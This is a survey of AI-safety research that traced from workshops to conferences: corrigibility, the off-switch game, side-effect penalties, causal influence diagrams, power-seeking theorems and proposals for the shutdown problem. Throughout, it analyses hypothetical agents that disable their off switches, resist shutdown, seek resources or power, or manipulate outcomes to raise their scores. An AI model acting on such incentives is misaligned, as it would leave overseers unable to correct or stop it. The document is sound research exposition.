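In December 2017, 17 months before SafeML, NeurIPS hosted *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, a workshop closer to the concerns of "Corrigibility". In their call, on the workshop's NeurIPS page, the organizers asked for work on learning complex rewards from people, on building reliable systems, and on the limited rationality and knowledge of machines and their users. The programme names twelve poster presenters but not the posters' titles, so we can't tell what share of the work was conceptual. Amanda Askell and Peter Eckersley are on the list, so this was probably where Askell presented the early version of Eckersley's argument against utility functions.

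Several talks addressed questions that also interest theorists of idealized agents. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017) describes Ian Goodfellow's argument that uncertainty about what people want isn't enough to make an agent safe. An adversarial example can make a system extremely confident in a wrong answer, and an agent that searches hard for reward may come across such examples in its own reward function. Soares and colleagues had doubted that uncertainty would solve the problem because the designers might misspecify how the agent learns.

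Hadrien Hendrikx spoke about interrupting groups of agents. Making each agent indifferent to its own interruption isn't enough, because agents affect one another. If somebody stops a self-driving car, the car behind it has to wait, so it may learn to prevent people from stopping the car in front.

The ML Safety Workshop of December 2022 was much larger. Its organizers' announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that explained how they related to existential risk from AI. The organizers believed no workshop at a leading machine-learning conference had emphasized such risks before. They invited work on alignment, including how to make agents corrigible and keep them from pursuing unintended subgoals.

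The programme of NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* lists 133 posters. Judging mostly by their titles, about nine (roughly 7%) are on the theory of agents or their rewards. They include a definition of deception in games, a way to measure misalignment between agents, and an analysis of "Calvinist decision traps". This one-day workshop had slightly more such papers than all nine SafeAI and AISafety volumes counted earlier, which had eight in total. None of the 133 titles mentions corrigibility, shutdown or interruption, even though the organizers had explicitly asked for work on corrigibility.

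One of the nine papers disputes the "reward hypothesis", a basic assumption of reinforcement learning that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. In the abstract on the NeurIPS page, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate claim to prove this false for three kinds of task: those with several objectives, those in which the agent should avoid risk, and a kind they call "modal". Their result covers rewards that depend only on the agent's present situation. If each extra coin an agent collects is worth less to it than the last, for example, no fixed reward per coin is right, because the value of the next coin depends on how many the agent already has.

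A designer can avoid the problem in this example by making the number of coins part of the situation. The result is also less of a problem for expected utility maximizers than it may seem, at least for risk, because a utility function can apply to the agent's whole history. It is a bigger problem for somebody who wants to train a real system with a simple reward.

### Side effects and a late instruction

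*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) is about agents that do unnecessary damage. A robot that gets a reward for crossing a room may break the furniture on the way, because its reward doesn't depend on the furniture's condition. People had already proposed penalties for side effects, but they hadn't agreed on what problem the penalties were supposed to solve.

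In this model, a human knows the true reward function and the agent has only a probability distribution over possible reward functions. At some random time, the human tells the agent the true function, and from then on the agent maximizes it. The agent can't learn anything about the function before then, so the question is how it should behave while it waits.

They prove that the agent should balance the reward it expects to collect before the human tells it the true function against how well it will then be able to pursue whatever function it receives, averaged over the possible functions.

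For example, suppose a robot can take a short route worth 10, which pushes a crate permanently into a corner, or a longer route worth 8, which leaves the crate alone. It will later receive one of two tasks, each worth 20. One is to move the crate, which is impossible if the crate is stuck, and the other can be done either way. If the tasks are equally likely, the short route is worth 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 and the longer one is worth 8 + 20 = 28, so the robot takes the longer route. But if there is only a 5% chance that the task will be to move the crate, the short route is worth 10 + 0.95 × 20 = 29, so the robot takes the short route.

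The second theorem makes the problem easier to compute when the human has the same chance p of speaking up at every step. The agent can then use an ordinary reward function that gives a weight of 1 − p to the present reward and p to its future ability, without keeping track of how long it has waited. Efficient methods exist for problems of this form, while general problems with hidden information can be extremely hard to solve.

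Turner and colleagues then used the model to evaluate an existing method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of randomly chosen goals. They compared it with an ordinary maximizer in two small grid worlds, one with a crate that can get stuck in a corner and one with a person the agent may bump into. After ten steps, each agent switched to a new reward function. AUP did better for 780 of 1,000 random functions in the crate world, but for only 493 in the world with the person. The researchers aren't sure why the results differed so much.

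They also tried a function that rewarded the agent for reaching the goal and penalized the side effect. AUP had a large advantage, 472 points in the crate world and 495 in the other, but its inventors had designed it to pass this test. The reverse of that function is a more informative test, because an agent could do well on the original by giving up its ability to do the opposite. On the reverse, AUP scored only 2 points below the maximizer in the crate world and 20 points below it in the other.

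Turner and colleagues don't show that AUP solves their problem exactly, and they admit that a designer would find it hard to specify the probabilities of the possible reward functions. A designer could also have a formal account of the right motivation and still not know how to train a system to have it.

The model is further from corrigibility than it looks, because it leaves out the main difficulty of the shutdown problem, which is that an agent may interfere with its own correction. In the model, the human's message always arrives, at a time the agent can't affect. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that shares its surroundings with people might stop them from correcting it, to stay able to pursue its current objective.

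### What the calls ask for now

The word "agent" has changed meaning at these workshops. In the SafeML call, it could mean any system that acts on an objective, and the organizers listed side effects, reward hacking and resistance to interruption as topics. ICLR (2026) accepted a workshop on "agents in the wild", which uses the word for AI systems that people already use and covers their safety, security and trustworthiness.

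Other recent workshops are similarly practical. The AI4GOOD workshop at ICML 2026 asked for papers on evaluating and auditing models, deliberately provoking harmful behaviour to find weaknesses, and monitoring systems after release. *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, another ICLR workshop, dealt with making models interpretable, robust and aligned from training to deployment. NeurIPS 2025 had a workshop on the safety of robots and self-driving vehicles. Another that year, listed on the programme as "Reliable ML from Unreliable Data", promised to combine theory with practice, but its theory concerned shifting data, attacks and users who game algorithms.

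Researchers could still submit a paper on corrigibility to several of these workshops. The AI4GOOD organizers encouraged authors to submit even if they weren't sure their paper fit. But the emphasis has shifted away from corrigibility since 2022, when the ML Safety organizers explicitly asked for work on it.

A smaller conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), invited theorists somewhat more clearly. The theme of its *2nd Workshop on Safe AI*, held in Amsterdam in August 2026, was the safety of autonomous systems, but the organizers included foundations among the subjects. The workshop has the same short name as AAAI's SafeAI series, but the two are numbered separately.

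These calls are a small sample, since ICML (2026) alone had 44 workshops. They also don't reliably show what reviewers accept, as the absence of corrigibility papers in 2022 illustrates. Workshops may well have accepted conceptual papers that their organizers didn't ask for, and a paper on corrigibility did appear at an AAAI workshop in 2026.

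## Which workshop papers and ideas reached main tracks, and what changed on the way?

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a penalty to discourage an agent from causing side effects. The paper appeared at AISafety in August 2019 and at a larger AI ethics conference the next year. Two of the three researchers then wrote a follow-up for the main track of NeurIPS 2020. In three other cases, conceptual work took a less direct route, and a later paper, sometimes by different people, took up a question, a method or a claim from the workshops.

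### The off-switch game

The workshop paper *Corrigibility* (Soares and colleagues, 2015) left the shutdown problem unsolved. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) clearly builds on it, describing its own model as similar in spirit, but takes a different approach by treating the problem as a game between a human and a robot. *The Off-Switch Game* went online in November 2016 and appeared in the proceedings of IJCAI 2017. It doesn't mention a workshop version of its own.

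In the game, the robot has a plan and wants to maximize the human's utility, but it doesn't know how much the plan is worth to her. It has three options:

- It can carry out the plan at once, for instance by disabling its off switch.
- It can tell her the plan and wait. She then lets it go ahead or switches it off.
- It can switch itself off, which has utility 0.

Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its human overseer and a 40% chance of being worth −5. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4. If the robot waits and the overseer knows what she wants, she allows the plan when it is worth 10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −5. Waiting therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot leaves its off switch alone.

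Theorem 1 generalizes this. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. This is because the human's choice gives the robot free information about the plan, and a familiar result in decision theory is that free information can't make a rational decision maker worse off on average.

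This depends on the robot treating her choice as evidence. If it thought she pressed the button at random with probability 0.5, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 4 = 2, and it would act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case with the indifference results in "Corrigibility", where the agent learned nothing from a press about the value of its work.

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 8e, so the robot waits only if she errs less than a quarter of the time. A robot that is more confident in the plan waits only for a more reliable human. If it is 99% sure that the plan is worth 10, acting is worth 9.85 and waiting for a human who never errs is worth 9.9, so it waits only if she errs less than about once in 200 choices.

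In the paper, the human is more likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake, and the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². By Theorem 2, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the plan's real value. The second term is the robot's expected loss if her interventions were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch.

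A robot with too little uncertainty is hard to correct. If designers make it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, it becomes less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more plans to choose from.

Soares and colleagues had objected in 2015 that an agent can be uncertain about the details of an instruction that is itself a mistake. The off-switch game also leaves out this problem, because the robot's goal is the human's utility by definition, so the designers can't have given it the wrong goal. Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit, is that the robot can learn about the plan only from the button. With another source of information, it might disable the button, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

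Unlike "Corrigibility", the IJCAI paper has a second player and a positive theorem. It also draws on ideas that main-track reviewers already knew, including the value of information and the same group's earlier NeurIPS paper on robots that learn a person's goals while helping them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalized the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. That work grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of the small research meetings that MIRI supported.

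### Conservative agency

Designers can correct a bad reward function after they see a mistake, but by then a robot may have broken expensive equipment. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted an agent to keep its ability to pursue the right goal even before anyone had told it what that was. They introduced AUP, the penalty on changes in an agent's ability to pursue other, "auxiliary" goals. The agent maximizes

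R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s. Qᵢ(s, a) is how much reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals. If the robot does nothing, it could earn 10 on the first and 6 on the second. If it pushes a crate into a corner, it could earn 4 and 7. The changes add up to 6 + 1 = 7, and dividing by 10 + 6 = 16 gives about 0.44. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty is about 0.29, so the robot won't push the crate for a reward of 0.2.

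The penalty covers gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve, mainly because of the off switch. An agent that expects to be switched off soon can't achieve much, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve. If only losses counted, the agent would face no penalty for disabling it.

The experiments used five small grid worlds, each with one side effect the agent could cause: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. The table shows where each version of the agent failed.

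| Agent | Worlds it failed |
|---|---|
| Full AUP, planning nine steps ahead | None |
| AUP that learns without a model of the world | Off switch |
| AUP that penalizes only losses | Off switch |
| AUP that compares with the starting situation | Off switch, pallet |
| AUP that compares with never having acted | Vase |
| Relative reachability, an earlier method | Off switch, vase |
| Ordinary agent without a penalty | Crate, person, off switch |

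In the vase example, the vase would have fallen and broken if the agent had never acted. An agent that uses this outcome as its baseline rescues the vase to collect its reward, then puts it back so that it breaks, as it would have in the baseline. The full version avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that point on.

The agent without a model failed, which shows how much the method depends on looking ahead. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch a moment later, so looking only one step ahead shows little difference between disabling it now and doing nothing. In the paper's example, the unscaled penalty is 1 when it should be about 250. The full agent passed the test because the researchers gave it a perfect model of its very small environment.

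Random auxiliary goals were enough for this, and one test needed only five. Turner and colleagues take this result as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. They also proved that Q-learning, a standard learning method, converges with the new reward.

dblp lists a paper on relative reachability by Victoria Krakovna and three co-authors in the same AISafety session. Turner and colleagues expected that method to pass all five tests if it adopted their baseline and also penalized gains. Judging by the word "stepwise" in its title, Krakovna's group had already made the first change, so the people best placed to judge the paper were probably in the room.

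*Conservative Agency* (2019) changed very little before it reached AIES, the conference on AI, ethics and society that AAAI runs with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The preprint versions uploaded in February 2019, July 2019 and June 2020 are all between 71 and 72 kilobytes. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) cites the paper in the AIES proceedings under a longer title, "Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation". Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has a chapter under that title with almost the same abstract and the same list of contributions. The workshop version was already on CEUR-WS, which IJCAI's rules would have treated as formal publication, but AIES evidently accepted the paper anyway.

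AUP needed new experiments to get into NeurIPS. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley had presented a test environment called SafeLife at SafeAI. In their paper, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they wrote that AUP and similar penalties needed further research before people could apply them to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli did that research in SafeLife for *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). The old grid worlds had dozens of possible states, whereas SafeLife has billions, and small disturbances there can spread unpredictably.

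Random goals would have been too hard to learn in such an environment. Instead, the agent first took random actions for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. They also simplified the formula by dropping the division by Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅). The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

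| SafeLife task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Building patterns among more fragile cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |

Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must make an agent worse at its main task. In these experiments, AUP earned less reward than the ordinary agent on only one of the four tasks. A much simpler method, which penalizes any difference from the starting position, caused fewer side effects than AUP on two tasks but also earned less reward. It usually earned nothing on the task where new cells appear at random. The main comparison also tested agents in the environments they had trained in, which somewhat weakens the results.

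According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), all the reviewers found the empirical results significant and novel, but some thought the theory unclear and not very useful. During the discussion, somebody suggested dropping the theory section to make room for more detail on the experiments. The theoretical result is in an appendix in the preprint, so the researchers seem to have followed at least part of this advice. One reviewer raised their score from 7 to 8 after the authors' reply, but noted that others had doubts about the paper's novelty.

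Another paper on side effects, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), met a similar concern. According to the meta-review on its NeurIPS page, some reviewers at first objected to an evaluation limited to grid worlds, but the authors' reply satisfied them. A definition of side effects tested only in toy worlds could then still get into the main track, though with more difficulty.

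Turner has since criticized part of the approach. In a note on his blog post *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, he calls it a misconception that reward functions specify an agent's goals. He argues that reward changes how a system develops during training, and that the system needn't end up pursuing it. This weakens the inference from an ideal reward maximizer to a trained network, though it doesn't affect the experimental results.

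Other researchers still use the method. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs. These changes provide a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which the original method lacked.

### Causal influence diagrams

In the same AISafety session, Tom Everitt, Ramana Kumar, Krakovna and Shane Legg had a paper that used causal influence diagrams to model proposals for safe AGI. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects. An agent's decision is usually a square, its utility a diamond, and everything else a circle.

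Suppose a system forecasts tomorrow's wheat price and gets a score for accuracy. The diagram has a square for the forecast, circles for the harvest and the price, and a diamond for the score. An arrow goes from the harvest to the price. The price and the forecast have one arrow each to the score, which depends on how well they match. If traders read the forecast, another arrow goes from the forecast to the price.

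The arrows run from forecast to price to score, so the system may have an incentive to raise its score by moving the price towards its forecast. For instance, it might predict a crash that frightened traders then cause. If its operators keep the forecast secret until the price is known, they remove the arrow from forecast to price, and with it this incentive. The system still has a reason to be accurate, but traders no longer get the forecast in time to use it.

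The theory of these diagrams developed separately from the workshop paper. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) appeared online six months before the workshop. It gives graphical tests for whether an agent has an incentive to observe something or to intervene on it. The test for an intervention incentive is essentially whether a chain of arrows leads from the thing to the utility. The paper uses the tests to recover earlier findings about which uses of question-answering systems are dangerous. It also applies them to fairness, where they can show whether a system uses some fact about an applicant to infer a sensitive attribute.

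The test for intervention incentives was too broad. In the wheat example, arrows lead from the harvest to the price and on to the score, so the harvest passes the test. The system might do better if it could control the harvest, but it can't. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) pointed out that the earlier definitions included things an agent has no feasible way to achieve, and so overstated its incentives. The later replacement, an "instrumental control incentive", also requires a chain of arrows from the agent's decision to the thing in question. The harvest fails this test, but the price passes if traders read the forecast.

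*Agent Incentives* came out in February 2021, apparently in time for that month's AAAI conference. It gives proofs for four graphical tests. Two cover older concepts, the value of observing something and the value of controlling it. The other two cover instrumental control incentives and "response incentives", which exist when an agent's best policy has to react to changes in something. The tests are sound and complete, so an incentive can exist only where a test finds one, and some set of numbers for the diagram would produce any incentive a test finds. A chain of arrows therefore shows that an incentive is possible, but it may be negligible with the actual numbers.

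The 2021 paper acknowledges other limits of the method. The diagrams can't show which of two incentives is stronger, drawing them requires knowing the causal relationships in advance, and they work poorly when those relationships change. But a designer often knows the main causal relationships, because they follow from how the system works.

The 2021 paper cites the AISafety workshop paper, along with work on interruptibility and reward tampering, as an application of the diagrams. So the workshop paper was probably more useful as a demonstration for safety researchers than as an early draft. The 2021 paper has more exact definitions and proofs. The line of work also always included fairness, which main-track reviewers were likely to know about.

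### From convergent goals to power-seeking

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to give a mathematical basis for Omohundro's argument that agents with almost any goal would want to protect themselves and acquire resources. They presented their model as a poster in Phoenix and credit its core idea to Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of "Corrigibility".

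The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and takes an action in each, and some actions produce more resources. Its total utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions. The question is whether the agent will leave a region alone if it doesn't care what happens there.

By Theorem 2, every optimal strategy for an agent that is indifferent to a region exploits that region if the agent can extract resources from it without a lasting loss and those resources let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares a little about the region. Suppose the state of the region can change the agent's utility by at most 5, and the extracted resources would raise its utility elsewhere from 20 to 26. The gain of 6 is larger, so the agent still exploits the region.

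The paper illustrates this with a universe of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit anywhere to get one unit of energy and use that unit to change a 0 elsewhere to a 1. If people live in a region of 100 bits that the agent doesn't care about, and there are at least 100 zeros elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns at least 99 of the people's bits. If the agent cares about their region, it burns their bits or sets as many of them as it can to 1, which probably isn't what the people want either.

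Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer several writers who expected powerful machines to trade with people or ignore them. In the model, an agent trades only if it can't get more by force. Plentiful resources in space don't protect the Earth, because the agent can take the Earth's resources as well.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" admits that its theorems aren't difficult and will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro convincing. Most of the conclusion follows from the assumption that extra resources never hurt and sometimes help. The agent is also a perfect planner outside its own universe, so the model can represent the agent's death only with special rules. Still, the theorems show which claims a critic has to deny, such as that taking the resources would have no lasting downside.

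Turner, Smith and colleagues returned to Omohundro's claim with a different model in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The preprint appeared in December 2019, and NeurIPS accepted the paper for its 2021 conference. The paper models the world as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. It defines power as the average reward an agent could achieve from a given state across many possible goals, rather than assuming that some things are resources.

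Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average, so that state has a power of 1/2. If the agent can choose which of two states to stay in, it can get the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

The main theorem is about how many reward functions make an action optimal. Suppose an agent can end up switched off or settle in any of three rooms, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes. Being switched off has the highest reward in six of them, and a room does in the other 18. So for three quarters of these reward functions, the best policy avoids being switched off.

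The proof pairs each reward function that makes shutdown best with one that makes a room best, by swapping the rewards for shutdown and that room. At least as many rearrangements of any set of rewards must therefore favour staying on as favour shutdown. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, where a dead player stays in one "game over" state and a living one can reach thousands of others.

The table compares the two models.

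| | 2016 workshop paper | NeurIPS paper |
|---|---|---|
| World | Separate regions that share a pool of resources | Any finite Markov decision process |
| Goal | One fixed utility function | All rearrangements of a reward function |
| What agents seek | Resources | Power, or the ability to achieve many goals |
| Result | The agent exploits a region if the gains elsewhere are large enough | Most goals favour keeping options open |
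| Condition | Resources are cheap and useful | One set of options contains a copy of the other |

The main advance in Turner and colleagues' later paper is that it defines "most goals" exactly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could show what an agent with a given goal would do under certain conditions, but they had no way to count goals. Turner and colleagues also modeled shutdown directly as a state the agent can't leave.

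"Most" is still open to objection, because people don't choose reward functions by rearranging rewards at random. A designer who wants an obedient robot might make shutdown on command very rewarding, and that reward function could be one of the exceptions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their proofs also require optimal behaviour in a fully observable world, and the shutdown result requires an agent that maximizes only its long-run average reward. They expect the conclusions to hold more widely but don't prove it.

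"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" cites the workshop paper "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals", but only in passing. The related-work section lists it among sources for the hypothesis that advanced agents will acquire resources, next to "Corrigibility" and "The Off-Switch Game" as sources on resisting deactivation. It doesn't compare the two papers' models. The abstract claims "the first formal theory of the statistical tendencies of optimal policies", which is fair as long as one stresses "statistical". Turner, the lead author, knew the earlier paper well and has written that he was surprised that somebody had proved instrumental convergence even in a toy model. The result made him slightly more worried about unfriendly AI.

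NeurIPS accepted the power-seeking paper with stronger theorems in a standard framework and no experiments with trained agents in the main text, so it didn't require experiments in every conceptual paper.

### AIES and AAAI's special tracks

AAAI's ethics and safety researchers got their own conference, AIES, in 2018. It accepted 61 of 162 submissions that year (about 38%), so it was easier to get into than AAAI's main conference, but its papers still counted as full conference publications.

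AIES published at least two papers on idealized agents in its first three years, "Conservative Agency" and Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (2018). In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a person wants while helping them. Turner and colleagues cite Carey for showing that this approach needs a correct description of the goals people might have. Soares and colleagues had a related worry in their 2015 workshop paper, and Carey replied to the IJCAI paper along similar lines.

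AAAI later added special tracks to its main conference, one on safe and robust AI in 2023 and one on alignment in 2025. How much work on idealized agents they attracted is less clear. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) has references in AAAI's format, which suggests that it was written for an AAAI venue, but AAAI's workshops use that format too. The alignment track's review criteria mostly suit such work, though one of them, quality of evaluation, is hard to meet in a paper that consists mostly of definitions.

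AIES shares its name with AAAI's 2016 workshop, AI, Ethics, and Society, and probably grew out of that series, though the shared name is weak evidence of why AAAI and ACM founded it. The workshops' influence on the alignment track is easier to see, since the track's 2026 keywords included "corrigibility". Hadfield-Menell's group and Turner's give the clearest credit, as both explicitly cite "Corrigibility" as an AAAI workshop paper.

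## What became of corrigibility and quantilizers after the workshops?

Neither "Corrigibility" nor "Quantilizers" seems to have been republished in a journal or a conference's main track. Later papers on the shutdown problem appeared at larger conferences and in a philosophy journal, but most used new models and proved new theorems. Some ordinary methods for training language models closely resemble quantilizing, but a common one lacks Taylor's guarantee.

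### Two papers that stayed where they were

dblp's *Stuart Armstrong*, a publication list last updated in July 2024, has "Corrigibility" only once, as a 2015 workshop paper. The copy by Soares and colleagues on MIRI's website still carries the workshop's name above the title. A decade after the workshop, both Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, and Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, cited it as a workshop paper. For "Quantilizers", dblp lists the AAAI technical report.

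Armstrong published theory in the main tracks of conferences, including a 2016 UAI paper on interrupting agents, a 2018 NeurIPS paper on why an irrational agent's behaviour alone is not enough to infer its preferences, and a 2020 IJCAI paper on agents that learn their reward function as they act.

People sometimes still cite a paper from a workshop after it has been published in a conference's main track. IJCAI published "The Off-Switch Game" in 2017, but Hudson and Nayebi both cite it from that year's AAAI workshops. So the best-known main-track response to "Corrigibility" also seems to have appeared at an AAAI workshop.

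### A grant proposal between the workshop and the off-switch game

MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems* is a grant proposal by Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI. They take the word "corrigible" from the 2015 paper and promise to extend that paper's shutdown problem. They ask for $200,000 over two years, most of it for a postdoctoral researcher. This is presumably the project for which MIRI announced a $75,000 grant in February 2016.

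One of their ideas was that people press a shutdown button because the agent is doing something they don't want, so a press is evidence that its utility function is wrong. An agent that tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what it is might therefore let the person switch it off. Russell and LaVictoire planned to prove this or show that it was impossible, including in a game between an agent and a human. "The Off-Switch Game", which Russell co-wrote, went online in November 2016 with a proof for a simple version of that game. The proposal is good evidence of a connection between the workshop paper and the later one, but it doesn't prove that the first caused the second, since Russell was already working on robots that learn people's goals.

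The proposal also covered problems that the off-switch game leaves out. Russell and LaVictoire wanted a model in which the agent is part of its surroundings, because an agent that builds other agents is hard to describe without one. They imagined an automated scientist, spread over many computers, that shuts down on command but leaves its subagents running the laboratories. They hoped to have a minimal such model by summer 2016. In 2025, Hudson still listed the boundaries between agents as a subject for further research.

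### Other versions of the shutdown problem

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong presented "Safely Interruptible Agents" at UAI in 2016. They asked how a learning agent can avoid learning from its interruptions, which is an easier problem than finding a utility function that makes a perfect planner accept interruption.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for each box it fetches from the yard and 6 for each box it sorts indoors, but people stop half of its trips to the yard. If the robot learns from the rewards it actually receives, it values a trip at 5 and starts to avoid the yard. With Q-learning, the robot values each step by the best it could do next, regardless of what people then make it do, so a trip is still worth 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safe in this sense and that some other methods need only small changes to be safe too.

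According to Hudson, their approach works only if the model leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signal. The theorem does not cover a robot that knows about its off switch and can reach it, which is the kind of agent that worried Soares and colleagues.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, UAI 2023) defines a version of corrigibility called "shutdown instructability" and shows that it implies appropriate shutdown, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. In Nayebi's summary, the agent must shut down when told to, the human must give the command whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and stopping at once must do no harm on average. The condition on the human is demanding because the agent must keep people well enough informed to know when to stop it.

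Elliott Thornley wrote about the shutdown problem in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. In a 2025 proposal, he suggests that an agent should decide as though nothing it does can affect how long it will keep running. Suppose the agent treats a short run and a long run as equally likely, and ordinary work has a payoff of 10 in a short run and 12 in a long one, for an average of 11. Blocking the shutdown button makes a long run almost certain but lowers each payoff by 1. Because the agent still treats the two runs as equally likely, it values blocking the button at 10 and leaves it alone.

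Hudson objects that such an agent may give far too much weight to very unlikely events. Suppose a reckless action almost always gets the agent switched off early with a score of 2, but earns a score of 100 in the one case in a million where the agent keeps running. The agent still treats a short run and a long run as equally likely, so it values the action at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 and prefers it to ordinary work. This is similar to the failure with the coin and the mechanical arm in "Corrigibility", where the agent also judged an action by cases that the action had made rare.

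### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Rubi Hudson, of the University of Toronto, wrote in October 2025 that people had made little progress on goals that are both useful and corrigible since Soares and colleagues set out their conditions. That is fair if a solution has to work for any goal. The off-switch game, for instance, does not, because it assumes that the agent already wants to maximize a human's utility.

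Hudson's transformation takes a goal and turns it into one that accepts correction. It has three parts:

1. The designers let the agent reject any shutdown command or change of goal at no cost.
2. The agent's reward for an action is a prediction of how well it would do by its original goal if it took that action, rejected any correction, and then carried on as well as it could. It gets this reward whether or not it actually rejects anything.
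3. The agent gets a small bonus for choosing to accept corrections. It cares only about the reward for its present choice.

Suppose an agent's work is worth 10, disabling its off switch costs 1, and the programmers are going to ask it to stop. With a bonus of 1, its options are worth the following:

| What the agent does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Works and ignores the request | 10 | 10 |
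| Works and accepts the request | 0 | 11 |
| Disables the switch and ignores requests | 9 | 9 |
| Disables the switch but would accept requests | 9 | 10 |

The agent ignores the request under its original goal, but under the transformed goal it works until the programmers stop it. Because it can reject corrections without giving anything up, it has no reason to sacrifice anything to avoid them in another way. The bonus then makes it prefer not to reject them.

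Hudson's agent gets a bonus for being willing to accept a correction, even if nobody sends one. In theory, any positive bonus is enough. The simple shutdown reward in "Corrigibility" had to be almost exactly right, because the agent received it only after the shutdown button was pressed and so had a reason to cause or prevent a press.

The transformation also seems to solve the problem of the coin and the arm. The agent predicts what would happen if it ignored the press, and ignoring the press wouldn't change how the coin landed. It therefore expects 5 with or without the arm and has no reason to build it. Soares and colleagues had suggested roughly this kind of fix and left it for later work.

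Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible as long as the original goal places no value on avoiding change for its own sake. The agent also does just as well by its original goal until the first correction, provided the world responds to its actions and not to its goal. That condition could fail if, for example, people could read the agent's goal and treated the agent differently as a result. As Hudson acknowledges, the proofs mostly follow from the definitions, so their significance depends a lot on whether the definition of "corrigible" is a good one.

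By that definition, a goal is corrigible if making it certain to persist would not change the agent's best actions. An agent with such a goal has no reason to act *in order to* avoid correction, but it may still disable its off switch for another reason. Suppose it can save 0.01 by using the switch's wiring in its work. The predictions behind its reward assume that it would ignore the switch anyway, so the switch is worth nothing to it and it takes the wiring. Hudson notes the borderline case, in which the agent loses nothing by disabling the switch, and advises developers to ensure that it would lose something. The construction machinery in "Corrigibility" failed in much the same way, when the agent left out a safety feature to save a trivial amount.

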